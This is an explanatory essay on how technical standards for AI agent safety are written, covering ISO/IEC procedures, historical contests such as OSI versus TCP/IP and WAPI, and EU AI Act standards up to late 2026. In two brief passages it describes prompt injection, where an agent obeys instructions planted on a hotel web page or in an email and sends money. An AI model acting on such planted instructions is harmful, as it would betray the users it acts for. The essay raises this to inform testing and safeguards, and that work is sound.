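# Standards for AI agent safety: international bodies, national competition and the speed of standard-setting

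## What technical standards are, who writes them, and what AI agents change

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning and taking actions, often through software tools, with limited supervision. A technical standard is a published document that sets out agreed requirements, methods or terms, and following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Standards specify paper sizes, the shape of a plug and how a browser encrypts a card number. Companies, national agencies and international bodies are now writing them for AI agents. The United States and China each want to lead this work. Agents keep changing while these groups draft the standards.

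A flight booking shows some of what there is to standardise. On 12 November 2026 four companies announced that an AI agent had found, booked and paid for an airline ticket, as FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026) reported. The agent, built by Booked AI, fetched live fares through Travelport, which connects airlines to travel sellers. The traveller approved a specific booking and price, and a Mastercard system called Verifiable Intent tied that approval to the payment, so that a mismatch would have stopped the sale. The agent never received the card number, which stayed in a vault run by the fourth company, Basis Theory. This was a demonstration, with no launch date. Mastercard (2026) had announced a smaller one in March, in which an agent booked and paid for a car from Incheon airport to a hotel in Seoul. Business travellers already have a similar product. PYMNTS's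 *Amex Lets Claude Book Corporate Travel* (2026) described an integration, launched in July, that lets Anthropic's assistant Claude book trips through American Express Global Business Travel.

The airline in such a sale faces a buyer that is neither the traveller nor a travel agency it knows. Hoyles, in *How shopping and paying for travel is changing*, a presentation from the airlines' trade association IATA, argued that carriers need to know who or what is acting for the customer and what the agent has authority to do. Even the person who sent the agent may be vague about its authority. Mills (2026) pointed out in *Seeking Value* that a request to book "within company policy" does not specify whose policy applies. Mastercard's check avoids this problem for a single purchase by requiring the traveller to approve an exact price. It does not measure the agent's own behaviour, such as how often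 it misreads a request or what it does when a hotel's web page contains instructions planted by a stranger. It also does not settle who can halt the agent between approvals, or who is responsible for the agent when the airline reroutes the flight.

A standard for AI agents could settle at least four things: whom the agent acts for, what it may do, how it was tested and who can stop it. Industry has given these very uneven attention. Andrew Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, a consortium that writes authentication standards, including those behind passkeys (a replacement for passwords). In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), he named three requirements for agents that buy things: a verifiable identity, limits set by a human, and a way to trace and withdraw authority. He did not include testing, which is unsurprising given FIDO's focus on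 authentication, but an agent could meet all three requirements and still make mistakes, such as booking the wrong flight.

### Five kinds of standard

Standards differ in what they fix, and that decides how far any of them bears on safety.

Terminology standards define words, and ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, does this for AI. It defines an AI agent as an automated entity that responds to its surroundings and acts to achieve its goals, which is broad enough to include a thermostat. ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, uses a narrower definition, in which an agent interprets goals, forms an intent and acts on a user's behalf, often by using tools or other agents. Two committees working from these different definitions would write rules for different sets of products.

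Interoperability standards let systems from different makers work together. TLS, the encryption behind the padlock in a browser, lets any browser connect privately to any online shop. Shikiar fairly credits the padlock with making online shopping possible on a large scale, though a fraudulent shop can have one too. The flight demonstration relied on another interoperability standard, IATA's New Distribution Capability, a common format for airline offers.

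Management process standards set requirements for how an organisation operates. ISO 9001, the best known, requires a company to define its quality procedures, follow them, keep records and correct faults. An auditor certifies the company, not its products. ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to organisations that build or use AI.

Test method standards specify how to measure something. In the Vickers hardness test, set out in ISO 6507, a laboratory presses a diamond pyramid into a metal with a set force and measures the dent. Two laboratories that follow the standard should get the same number for the same piece of steel, but the standard does not specify how hard the steel should be.

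Performance thresholds set the result a product must achieve. The European standard for bicycle helmets, EN 1078, sets an upper limit of 250 g on the acceleration of a dummy head inside the helmet when it strikes an anvil. The same document also contains the test, and many standards mix kinds in this way. Only a threshold lets a buyer conclude that a product is safe enough in some stated respect, and that conclusion is only as reliable as the test.

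### The bodies that write them

ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, are associations of national standards bodies, with one member for each country, such as ANSI for the United States, SAC for China and BSI for the United Kingdom. Only the national members vote, but companies' engineers do much of the drafting as experts, and companies' views feed into the national positions. ISO and IEC run a joint committee on information technology, whose subcommittee SC 42 has handled AI since 2017. According to ISO, ANSI provides SC 42's secretariat, and the subcommittee's liaison organisations include ITU, the engineers' association IEEE, the European Commission, the World Trade Organization and Consumers International. These organisations can comment and propose new projects but cannot vote.

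ITU's members are states, though companies and universities can join its technical work as a lesser class of member. Governments therefore influence it more directly than they do ISO or IEC. The IETF, which maintains TLS and other internet protocols, has no national members. Anyone can join a mailing list and contribute to the discussion, participants speak as individuals, and working group chairs look for "rough consensus" instead of counting votes. The W3C, which writes standards for the web, has paying member organisations but drafts largely in public.

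Europe has three recognised standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI), which write some of their standards at the European Commission's request. National bodies also write standards for domestic use. Industry consortia such as FIDO set their own rules and can move as fast as their members can reach agreement. A specification from a consortium or a single company may also become a de facto standard, meaning that it is common in the market without any formal body's approval.

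### From proposal to publication

Procedures differ between bodies, but AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* finds six stages common to all of them. ISO and IEC have the most explicit procedures. The table follows ISO/IEC (2026), the first single rulebook for both organisations, which took effect on 5 October 2026. In ISO's scheme, "participating members" are the national bodies that take an active part in a given committee.

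| Stage | Document | Period for votes or comments | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | Preliminary work item | None | A formal proposal within 24 months, or cancellation |
| Proposal | New work item proposal | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair so decides | Two-thirds of participating members voting, and experts from at least four or five of them |
| Preparatory | Working draft | None | Consensus in the working group |
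| Committee (the chair may skip it) | Committee draft | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft | Consensus of participating members, as the chair judges it |
| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | Final draft | 6 weeks | The same two conditions |
| Publication | International Standard | None | Publication within 6 weeks |

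At their default lengths, the voting and comment periods total 38 weeks, excluding time for drafting and revision. The total can fall to 20 weeks if the committee uses a short proposal ballot, skips the committee draft, and produces an enquiry draft that passes without technical changes and so goes straight to publication.

Development time now also has a hard upper limit. *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* (Rossi, 2026) announced that a single deadline would replace ISO's several development tracks. A project must reach the approval stage within 36 months, with one extension of up to 12 months for an International Standard, or the central office cancels it. Circulating the final draft, voting on it and publishing it can take another 24 weeks. A project that uses all its time is therefore published about three and a half years after the committee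 accepted it, or four and a half with the extension. The committee must also cancel a project, or turn it into another type of document, if the standard is likely to arrive so late that companies will have adopted something else.

Under these rules, consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned. It does not require unanimity, and sustained opposition does not amount to a veto. The committee's leadership alone decides whether consensus exists, which is one reason countries care who holds the chairs and secretariats.

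The deadline may not speed things up. A long-serving member of the ISO/IEC committee on information security, writing in ISO27001security's *Updated ISO/IEC Directives*, expected some standards to come out less mature and thought national bodies could stall a project they dislike until it runs out of time. The member wrote this before the rules took effect and called the opinion cynical. But the rules do let a country with one ally delay a project by months, even though it cannot outvote the rest. Committees must respond to every comment, and two participating members who object to the secretariat's plan for a committee draft can force a meeting on it.

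Committees can also publish documents that take less time than a full International Standard. A Technical Specification suits a subject still under development. It can contain requirements, and it skips the enquiry stage, needing only a working draft and a two-thirds majority in an eight-week ballot. A Publicly Available Specification is meant for urgent market needs and can be a text that an outside organisation has already published. It needs only a simple majority in one eight-week ballot, and lapses after six years at most unless the committee converts it. A Technical Report is informative only and cannot contain requirements. The quicker specifications represent weaker agreement, and the rules allow competing ones on the same subject. For full International Standards, Rossi described a new process, replacing the old fast track, that lets ISO and IEC adopt an outside document if it fills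 a recognised gap. This could matter a good deal for agents, since companies have tended to write the protocols first.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

Standards bodies cannot fine anyone, so standards get their force from other sources, most directly from law. Legislators can write a standard's number into a regulation, or they can use the European Union's approach of harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. A company may comply in some other way, but then it has to make the case that it does.

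Governments can get a similar effect by setting rules for their own purchases. US federal agencies that protect sensitive data with encryption must use modules validated against FIPS 140, a government standard, so suppliers who want federal customers build to it.

Contracts can have the same effect between private companies. The vault in the flight demonstration complied with PCI rules. An industry council founded by the card networks writes these rules, and the networks impose them on those who handle card numbers. Contract terms also helped chip cards spread in the United States. Switching was optional, but from October 2015 the networks made whichever party had not adopted the chip bear the cost of counterfeit fraud. Insurers can apply similar pressure. In the 1890s, American fire insurers helped fund the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, because they were paying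 for the damage from electrical fires.

The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade obliges member governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. A country whose rule differs may have to justify it, so every large economy has a reason to want the international standard to resemble its own. The WTO recognises a standard as international by six principles, including openness, impartiality and consensus, and ISO and IEC present their procedures as a safeguard for these principles. The WTO agreement covers goods, however, and how far it applies to an agent sold as an online service is open to dispute.

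### What agents change

In the founding document of a group doing preparatory work for standards on agent identity, ITU argues that existing frameworks for identity and trust assume human users or static services. It says they do not fully address authority that shifts as agents delegate, trust that parties must keep re-evaluating, or large numbers of agents dealing with one another. The difficulty extends beyond identity and affects some of the five kinds of standard more than others.

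An agent's behaviour varies between runs, and this affects test methods and thresholds more than other parts of a standard. Two helmets from one mould will perform much alike in an impact test, but an agent that receives the same request twice may take different steps, because the model picks its words partly at random and the websites it visits change. One successful run proves little, so a test has to estimate a failure rate. Suppose a standard allowed one serious error in 1,000 bookings. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5% once n reaches roughly 3/p. The tester would therefore need about 3,000 runs without a failure to have 95% confidence that the agent meets the limit. Each run would need a realistic setting and a person or program to judge the result. A looser threshold takes fewer runs to test but soon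 gives little reassurance. An agent that gets 99% of bookings right has only about a 37% chance of completing 100 of them without an error. The standard must also fix the tasks, websites and scoring, or two laboratories will report different rates for the same agent.

Interoperability standards have trouble handling authority that passes along a chain. In a corporate booking, the employer sets a policy, an employee makes a request, Claude interprets it, and a travel company's system deals with the airline. Shikiar points to OAuth, the standard by which a user lets one application into an account on another, as proof that limited and revocable authority works across the internet. But OAuth usually covers only one step, from a user to an application. In a chain, no link should be able to pass on more authority than it received, the airline must be able to trace the request to a person, and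 a withdrawal of permission has to reach every agent that holds part of it. The Paypers' *Mastercard completes first live agentic transaction in Singapore with DBS and UOB* describes the Singapore version of Mastercard's scheme, which gives each agent its own payment token and records the customer's consent before the purchase. That is enough when one agent books one ride to the airport. Longer chains also make terms ambiguous, because a word like "user" may mean the employer, the employee or another agent.

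Users also add tools after testing. With a common protocol such as MCP, connecting an agent to a new service can take minutes. Tools that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can both read email and make payments could act on a stranger's emailed instructions to send money. Ten tools make 45 pairs to check, and an eleventh adds ten more. This undermines test methods that assume a finished product. A standard could tie a certificate to a fixed list of tools, but many users would go beyond that list within the first week. It could instead require a new test for every addition, but few suppliers would pay for that. It might be better to test the layer of permissions between the agent and its tools, because that layer changes less often, but the certificate would then not cover the agent itself.

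Agents that each pass their own test can still produce absurd results when they interact. This has already happened with much simpler software. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two booksellers on Amazon asking millions of dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the second seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each rule made commercial sense, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.27 every round, and it passed $23 million before anyone stepped in. Both programs used the marketplace as intended, so no interoperability standard would have caught the fault, and testing either program alone would have missed it. Agents that negotiate in ordinary language can go wrong in far more ways. A test method would have to specify which other agents the tested agent will meet, and nobody can list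 those in advance.

Model updates are a problem for certification because a supplier can replace the model behind an agent without changing the product's name. The measured failure rate then describes a system that no longer exists. Management process standards cope best with updates because they certify the organisation, so an auditor can check that the company retests after every update, whichever model it uses. However, the buyer learns less about the agent itself from this kind of certificate.

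Standards also become outdated. Under the ISO and IEC rules, a first edition can stand for up to five years before its committee must review it. The committee may start a revision sooner, but the revised text has to go through drafting, enquiry and approval again. A formal correction can fix a mistake but is not allowed to update outdated content. The fastest official response is a clarification, which is due within four weeks after the responsible group accepts the question, but it is not allowed to add or change any requirement.

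## How earlier contests between national standards ended, 1980 to 2010

Governments fought over standards for computer networks and wireless equipment decades before they took an interest in AI agents. Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, argued that in many such disputes both sides wanted a common rule and disagreed only about which one, and that bargaining power settled the choice. Economists would call this choosing a point on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes from which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Allocating the radio spectrum caused little conflict before the 1970s, because states mainly wanted to avoid an outcome that was bad for all of them. It became contentious once new technologies changed what states wanted and how much power they had.

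### The coordination game

Mattli and Büthe (2003), in *Setting International Standards*, drew on the Battle of the Sexes, a game theory model in which a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. In the version below, two states each choose standard A or B. State 1's companies already build to A and State 2's to B. State 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | State 2 chooses A | State 2 chooses B |
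|---|---|---|
| **State 1 chooses A** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **State 1 chooses B** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

Either common standard is stable because neither state gains by switching on its own. When both use A, State 2 would prefer that both used B, but its payoff drops from 2 to 1 if it switches alone. If State 1 switched alone, its payoff would drop from 4 to 0. The same reasoning holds for B with the states reversed. Separate standards are not stable, because either state can raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by adopting the other's standard.

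Each would rather the other gave in, though, and both do worse if neither does. The game has a third equilibrium, in which each state chooses at random and picks its own standard 80% of the time. They then choose the same standard only 32% of the time, and each state's expected payoff is 1.6, less than the 2 it would have got by conceding at once. David and Monroe (1994), in *Standards development strategies under incomplete information*, used the same game to ask why standards committees take so long. A state can avoid the stalemate by moving first. If State 1 commits to A before State 2 has chosen, State 2's best reply is A, and State 1 gets 4.

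If each state instead has a home market large enough to support its own standard, each gets 2.5 from separate standards and still only 2 from conceding. A state that had conceded would therefore gain by returning to its own standard (A for State 1, B for State 2). Separate standards are now the only stable outcome, although they yield 5 in total and a common standard would yield 6. State 1 could in principle pay State 2 to agree on A, and any payment between 0.5 and 1.5 would leave both better off than with separate standards. Cheap patent licences might serve as such a payment.

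These figures are only illustrative. Mattli and Büthe used ranks from 1 to 4, which cannot meaningfully be added, and they called such two-player models "surely too simple" to describe real standardisation. Still, the game shows why agreements on compatibility need little policing: a state that has adopted the common standard has no reason to leave. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, noted that realist scholars expected cooperation to be harder in a Prisoners' Dilemma, where each side gains by breaking the deal. A country might gain in this way by skimping on costly safety rules that others follow.

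### OSI against TCP/IP

In 1977 representatives of the British computer industry asked ISO to write standards that would let computers from any maker exchange data. French and American representatives supported the request, and the project became Open Systems Interconnection, or OSI. Russell (2013) described it in *The Internet That Wasn't* as partly an attempt to open competition with IBM and the telephone monopolies. Delegates from ten countries came to the first full meeting in 1978. By 1984 ISO had published the reference model, which divides a network's work into seven layers. Standards for email, directories and other functions followed.

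In 1975 an international group led by the American engineer Vint Cerf had submitted the competing protocol to the CCITT, the forerunner of ITU's standards arm. Telephone engineers there rejected it as too risky and untested. Cerf then went to work for ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, where he and Robert Kahn directed a small community of contractors developing TCP/IP. On 1 January 1983 ARPA stopped supporting the old protocol on its network, so contractors had to switch to TCP/IP to stay connected.

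The US government then decided to move away from TCP. The Defense Department had standardised on TCP, while the Commerce Department favoured ISO's transport protocol. The National Research Council (1985) described ISO's protocol as partly derived from TCP but incompatible with it. The council recommended a gradual move to OSI, and the Defense Department accepted. The Commerce Department followed with a purchasing rule called GOSIP. According to *GOSIP Overview*, the government adopted the rule on 15 February 1989 and began enforcing it on 15 August 1990. European governments also backed OSI.

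The American rule required less than its reputation suggested. *Explaining the Role of GOSIP* (Cerf and Mills, 1990) pointed out that it covered only new networks and major upgrades, and that agencies could run other protocols alongside OSI. Agency heads could grant waivers, and NIST, the standards agency that issued the rule, was not responsible for enforcing it. OSI's standards for routing, network management and directories were also still incomplete. Cerf had an obvious interest in reading the rule this way, but Mills worked for NIST, the agency that had issued it.

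An agency could therefore comply by buying OSI products and keep using TCP/IP. Observers cited by Tech Monitor said that agencies left most of the OSI technology they bought under the rule in its wrapping, though the publication gave no count. A federal panel, whose findings NIST (1994) summarised, concluded that no single protocol family met all the government's needs and that agencies should weigh costs and the products on the market. The obligation ended with NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995), which let agencies buy products built to the IETF's standards instead.

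Russell blamed OSI's failure largely on its openness. Anyone with an interest could take part, so the committees contained IBM and the telephone monopolies as well as the people trying to escape them. When computer and telephone engineers could not agree on how to move data, they put both designs into the standard, which made it larger and more complicated. Companies also had to buy OSI documents on paper from ISO, while they could implement the internet protocols for free. Chiappa (2013), who worked on the internet, thought this history pretty accurate but too focused on the standards process. Chiappa thought TCP/IP's head start in users mattered a great deal, because a bigger network lets each user reach more people. The two explanations are hard to separate, since the slow process was one reason OSI had so few users.

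In terms of the game, TCP/IP took the first-mover position by being installed on working networks, and everyone else eventually conceded. But the contest was not between two states, since Americans helped to start OSI, and Cerf and Kahn drew on a method of sending data designed by a Frenchman, Louis Pouzin. The market did not choose TCP/IP without government help either. The US government paid to develop TCP/IP and add it to the Unix operating system, even though it also ordered its agencies to buy OSI products. ARPA's mandate to use TCP/IP worked and the mandate to buy OSI did not, probably because a contractor that ignored ARPA lost its network connection, while an agency that left its OSI software unused lost nothing it relied on.

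### WAPI against 802.11i

In 2003 the Chinese government announced that wireless devices sold in China must support WAPI, a Chinese method for checking who joins a wireless network and encrypting the traffic. The IEEE was then developing 802.11i, its own replacement for the weak security of early Wi-Fi. According to Ellinger (2006), foreign manufacturers had to partner with one of 11 Chinese companies, and the US State Department objected. China suspended the requirement in April 2004, before it took full effect.

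China's home market was large enough to make a separate standard attractive, but American pressure made one harder to keep. The Chinese government then tried to make WAPI the international standard, which would have let it avoid conceding. Talks on combining the two designs failed. According to an IEEE document described by Tech Monitor, Chinese regulators walked out of a meeting in Germany in February 2005, and WAPI's backers would accept only full approval of their text. The IEEE sent this document to ISO's voters before the ballot, so it presents one side's case.

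China submitted WAPI for a fast-track ballot in October 2005, alongside a separate ballot on 802.11i. Redmond Channel Partner's *China's Wireless Encryption Standard Rejected* (2006) reported that voting ended on 8 March 2006. InformationWeek reported that documents obtained by EE Times showed 22% support for WAPI and 86% for 802.11i. China Economic Review's *Wireless standard rejected* reported that eight of 25 members, or 32%, supported WAPI. The two figures for WAPI may cover different groups of voters, but both are far below the two-thirds ISO requires. If the EE Times percentages share a denominator, at least 8% of members voted for both standards, so not everyone saw the ballots as a choice between China and the United States.

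The reasons for the defeat are disputed. Fierce Network's *802.11i gets favorable vote from ISO* cited WAPI's closed drafting and its incompatibility with 802.11i. According to InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat*, the Chinese group behind WAPI alleged a conspiracy and asked ISO to investigate, offering what it said were 49 pieces of evidence that the IEEE had misled voters. A Chinese telecommunications expert quoted in Softpedia's *China Accuses IEEE of Conspiracy Against WAPI* blamed the loss on Intel's hold on the market. The expert's explanation and Fierce Network's could both be true, since countries whose companies already sold equipment for the IEEE's standards had a reason to support 802.11i whatever they thought of the drafting process. The result is weak evidence of which standard was more secure.

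It also did not make China give up WAPI. Lenovo, Huawei and 20 other companies had just formed a group to promote the standard. Three years later the China National Body (2009) told the ISO committee that it would not adopt 802.11i as a national standard, citing security loopholes, and that WAPI was spreading quickly at home. Around the same time Chinese regulators began approving Wi-Fi phones on condition that they also supported WAPI, and manufacturers built both into the same handset. The two-by-two game does not include this outcome. Supporting both standards required extra engineering, but it let China keep WAPI without cutting its users off from networks abroad.

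### What the WTO agreement requires

ISO could not order China to adopt 802.11i, but its vote affected China's position under the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*. Article 2.4 requires members to base their technical regulations, which are mandatory rules for products, on international standards, including those about to be completed. A regulation that follows such a standard for a legitimate purpose is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

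A country can invoke the exception for ineffective or inappropriate standards because of its climate, geography or fundamental technological problems. National security is among the objectives a regulation may pursue, and the preamble of the WTO agreement adds that no country should be prevented from protecting its essential security interests. The exception is easier to invoke than it may look, because the complaining country has the burden of proof. Peru won a case against the European Communities over which fish could be called "sardines", but the WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 2002 that Peru had to prove that the international standard was effective and appropriate.

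No WTO panel ruled on WAPI. In 2003 China could have argued that the existing international standard for Wi-Fi was ineffective, since researchers had broken its encryption. The United States could have answered that a better one, 802.11i, was being developed. Once ISO had approved 802.11i as an international standard, a new WAPI mandate would have been harder to defend.

The game with payoffs of 2.5 for separate standards shows the effect. Suppose A becomes the international standard, and State 2 loses one point in trade if it makes B mandatory. State 2 would then get only 1.5 from holding out, so it adopts A for a payoff of 2. The WTO duty restores the common standard and raises the total from 5 to 6, but State 1 gets 4 of the 6. The duty therefore gives states more reason to fight over the vote in ISO.

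The agreement has gaps. Voluntary standards fall under a separate Code of Good Practice, and governments must ensure that their central standards bodies accept and follow it (Du, 2019, *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*). The agreement excludes services and the specifications that governments write for their own purchases. Article 2.4 would therefore not apply to a purchasing rule like GOSIP, even if the rule departed from an international standard.

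The text also does not list the bodies whose standards count as international. In 2000 the WTO committee that oversees the agreement adopted six principles for recognising them: transparency; openness; impartiality and consensus; relevance and effectiveness; coherence; and attention to developing countries. Weiss (2016) concluded that a standard's status depends on the process behind it rather than the name of the organisation. This reading suits American bodies such as the IEEE and ASTM (which published Weiss's article), because they are not federations of national members as ISO is. It would also have counted against WAPI because of how China drafted it. The principles do not assign anyone to certify a standard in advance, so a government may learn whether one qualifies only when another country brings a complaint.

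### Power, organisation and products in use

Even a powerful state has only one vote in ISO, so it has to exert its influence in some other way. In *Standards for global markets*, Büthe and Mattli (2010) doubted that economic power explains much of who wins. They surveyed standards managers in five manufacturing industries in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom in 2001 and 2002, and received 1,385 responses. Among European firms, 93% thought standards should be developed first and foremost at the international level, compared with 52% of American firms. American firms also reported more often that the first drafts of ISO and IEC standards differed from their own practice. The United States and Europe had similar economic weight, so power alone should not have produced such a gap.

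Büthe and Mattli attributed Europe's advantage over the United States in international standard-setting to organisation at home. A European country usually has one national standards body, which can alert firms to proposals early and settle on a single position. The United States has hundreds of competing standards developers. In Büthe and Mattli's survey, firms in both places rated early involvement as the most important reason for their successes. The survey relied on firms' own accounts and did not include Chinese companies or makers of network equipment, so it is of limited use in explaining OSI or WAPI. China presented a single position on WAPI and still lost heavily, after entering late with a design that few outsiders had helped to write.

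Formal approval did not decide these contests by itself, since ISO approved both OSI, which failed, and 802.11i, which succeeded. Both winners, TCP/IP and 802.11i, could build on products that people were already using. Governments had the most influence when they controlled access to something valuable. The US government got China to suspend a rule that affected trade, and ARPA moved its contractors to TCP/IP by threatening to disconnect them. But neither the American purchasing rule nor the pressure on China produced lasting adoption of the favoured standard. Two cases cannot establish a general rule, and both concerned interoperability, where each new user makes a standard more useful to the others. Safety thresholds lack that advantage; a bicycle helmet, for example, protects its wearer equally well whatever standard other people's helmets meet.

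## The first general AI standards and the European timetable, 2017 to 2026

The first international standards for AI covered vocabulary and company management, unlike OSI and WAPI, which covered how machines connect. Work on them began before anyone sold agents built on language models. ISO and IEC's joint committee created the subcommittee SC 42 at a 2017 meeting in Vladivostok, and it first met in April 2018. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) listed an American chair and an American committee manager, both in their posts since the start, and a Chinese convenor for the working group on computing methods. By July 2026 SC 42 had published 44 standards and was developing 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg.

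### What the general standards require

ISO/IEC 22989, the terminology standard, requires the least of an organisation. Besides its broad definition of an AI agent, it contains a scale of automation. At the bottom a person does everything, and at the top a system can change its own goals or field of use without outside control. The scale rates a system as a whole. This suits a driverless train better than the agent in the flight demonstration, which searched for fares on its own but needed the traveller's approval to pay. The standard also has no term for delegation, the transfer of limited authority from a person or agent to another agent. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 has been trying to keep the text current. In its *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), the committee reappointed an editor for an amendment and told experts to start reviewing the standard 18 months before its formal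 review in 2027.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires much more. A company has to decide which of its AI systems fall under the management system, write a policy, assign responsibilities and assess risks. It must also assess how each system could affect individuals and society, then monitor the results, audit itself and correct faults. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data, event logs and suppliers, and the company has to justify any it leaves out.

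The company also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the hardest questions about agents to the company that sells them. The standard does not set a maximum error rate or specify which actions need a person's approval, how far an agent may pass on its authority, or how quickly somebody must be able to stop it.

Many companies use the NIST AI Risk Management Framework like a formal standard, although it isn't one and nobody certifies companies against it. NIST published it in January 2023, on instructions from Congress. Of its four functions, "govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers what a system is for and whom it affects, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers what the organisation does about the risks it finds. One outcome under "manage" is that staff can override or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, which would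 include an agent. The framework sets no time limit or test for this, and NIST deliberately left each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. A companion document on generative AI, published in July 2024, deals mainly with the content that models produce and much less with the actions they take.

SC 42's more detailed document on stopping a system is ISO/IEC TS 8200, a Technical Specification from 2024. It describes how an automated AI system can hand control to a person or another system, and how to check that the handover works. SC 42 agreed to put the project to a ballot in April 2021, so even this lighter type of document took about three years.

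### Europe sets a legal deadline

Unlike these documents, the standards for the European Union's AI Act had a deadline. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, were to apply from 2 August 2026. Systems built into products such as medical devices had another year. The Act leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, without giving a figure.

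CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in 2021. In May 2023, the Commission asked them for standards on ten topics by April 2025. The Act was still a proposal then, so the committee began work on requirements that legislators could change.

JTC 21 could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) allows harmonised standards to build on ISO or IEC standards only if those are compatible with the Act's purpose and definitions. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it as the likelihood and severity of harm. A company that buys insurance against discrimination claims reduces its risk in ISO's sense, but does not reduce the harm to job applicants who are unfairly rejected. The European Trade Union Confederation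 (ETUC, 2024) reported in a newsletter that JTC 21 had declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC.

In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC told the Commission that their work on standards for the AI Act was significantly delayed. By April 2025 they expected to finish the standards in 2026, according to *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025). Later that month Kroet (2025) quoted a Commission spokesperson who raised the possibility of "alternative solutions" if the standards were not ready in time.

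On 23 June 2025 the Commission replaced its request with one that matched the final Act. The new deadline was 31 August 2025, ten weeks away. CEN and CENELEC had already said they would need until 2026, and they missed the deadline. A timeline presented to the Council of the EU gave the deadline as August 2026, but the decision itself sets the earlier date.

Their governing boards responded in October 2025 with what they called exceptional measures, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts and then send them to the working groups for final comments. If national members approved a draft at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a formal vote and deal with the enquiry comments in the next version. The aim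 was to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. A first edition could therefore contain faults that commenters had already pointed out.

The first draft, prEN 18286 on quality management, went out for public comment on 30 October 2025, according to the law firm CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). The drafts on risk management and logging followed in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry for the logging draft, *prEN 18229-1*, gives 12 February 2025 as the due date for public comment, so the draft went out more than 15 months late.

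By then the Commission had already proposed, in November 2025, amending the Act to postpone the high-risk rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) became law on 8 July 2026, 25 days before those rules would have applied. It postpones them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The recitals list late standards and the late appointment of national authorities among the reasons.

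### One cited standard

CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286 in July 2026. The Commission had not yet cited it, so the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that "This standard changes everything" was premature. The citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation. The standard apparently did not take the shortcut of skipping the formal vote, because CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records that a formal vote closed in June.

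The table combines the Commission's ten topics with the Luxembourg list of July 2026 and the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), which the Parliament's research service updated on 21 October 2026.

| Topic requested | Main document | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in July, cited in October |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft sent for comment in May |
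| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft sent for comment in May |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | In development |
| Accuracy | prEN 18281 (computer vision only) | In development |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |
| Robustness | None among the major titles listed | In development |

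The catalogue gives 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date for the logging standard. That is at least five months after the target set in October 2025, and three months after the Commission's request expires, unless the Commission extends it. If citation then takes three months, as it did for EN 18286, companies would have about three months to apply the standard before the first high-risk rules take effect.

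None of the major JTC 21 or SC 42 titles on the Luxembourg list mentions agents, although SC 42 took up agents separately in 2025 and 2026. The general standards can still apply to agents. EN 18286 applies to any organisation that provides AI systems, so the supplier of an agent that screens job applicants could use it to show that its quality management meets Article 17 of the Act. The supplier of an agent that books flights would not normally need it, because travel booking is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Europe's most developed AI standards therefore have little bearing on much of the commercial activity in which agents are spreading.

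A high-risk agent also presents problems that a quality system cannot solve. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. It recommends that suppliers begin by listing all the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. This is sound advice for an agent with a fixed set of tools, but the list goes out of date whenever a user connects another tool.

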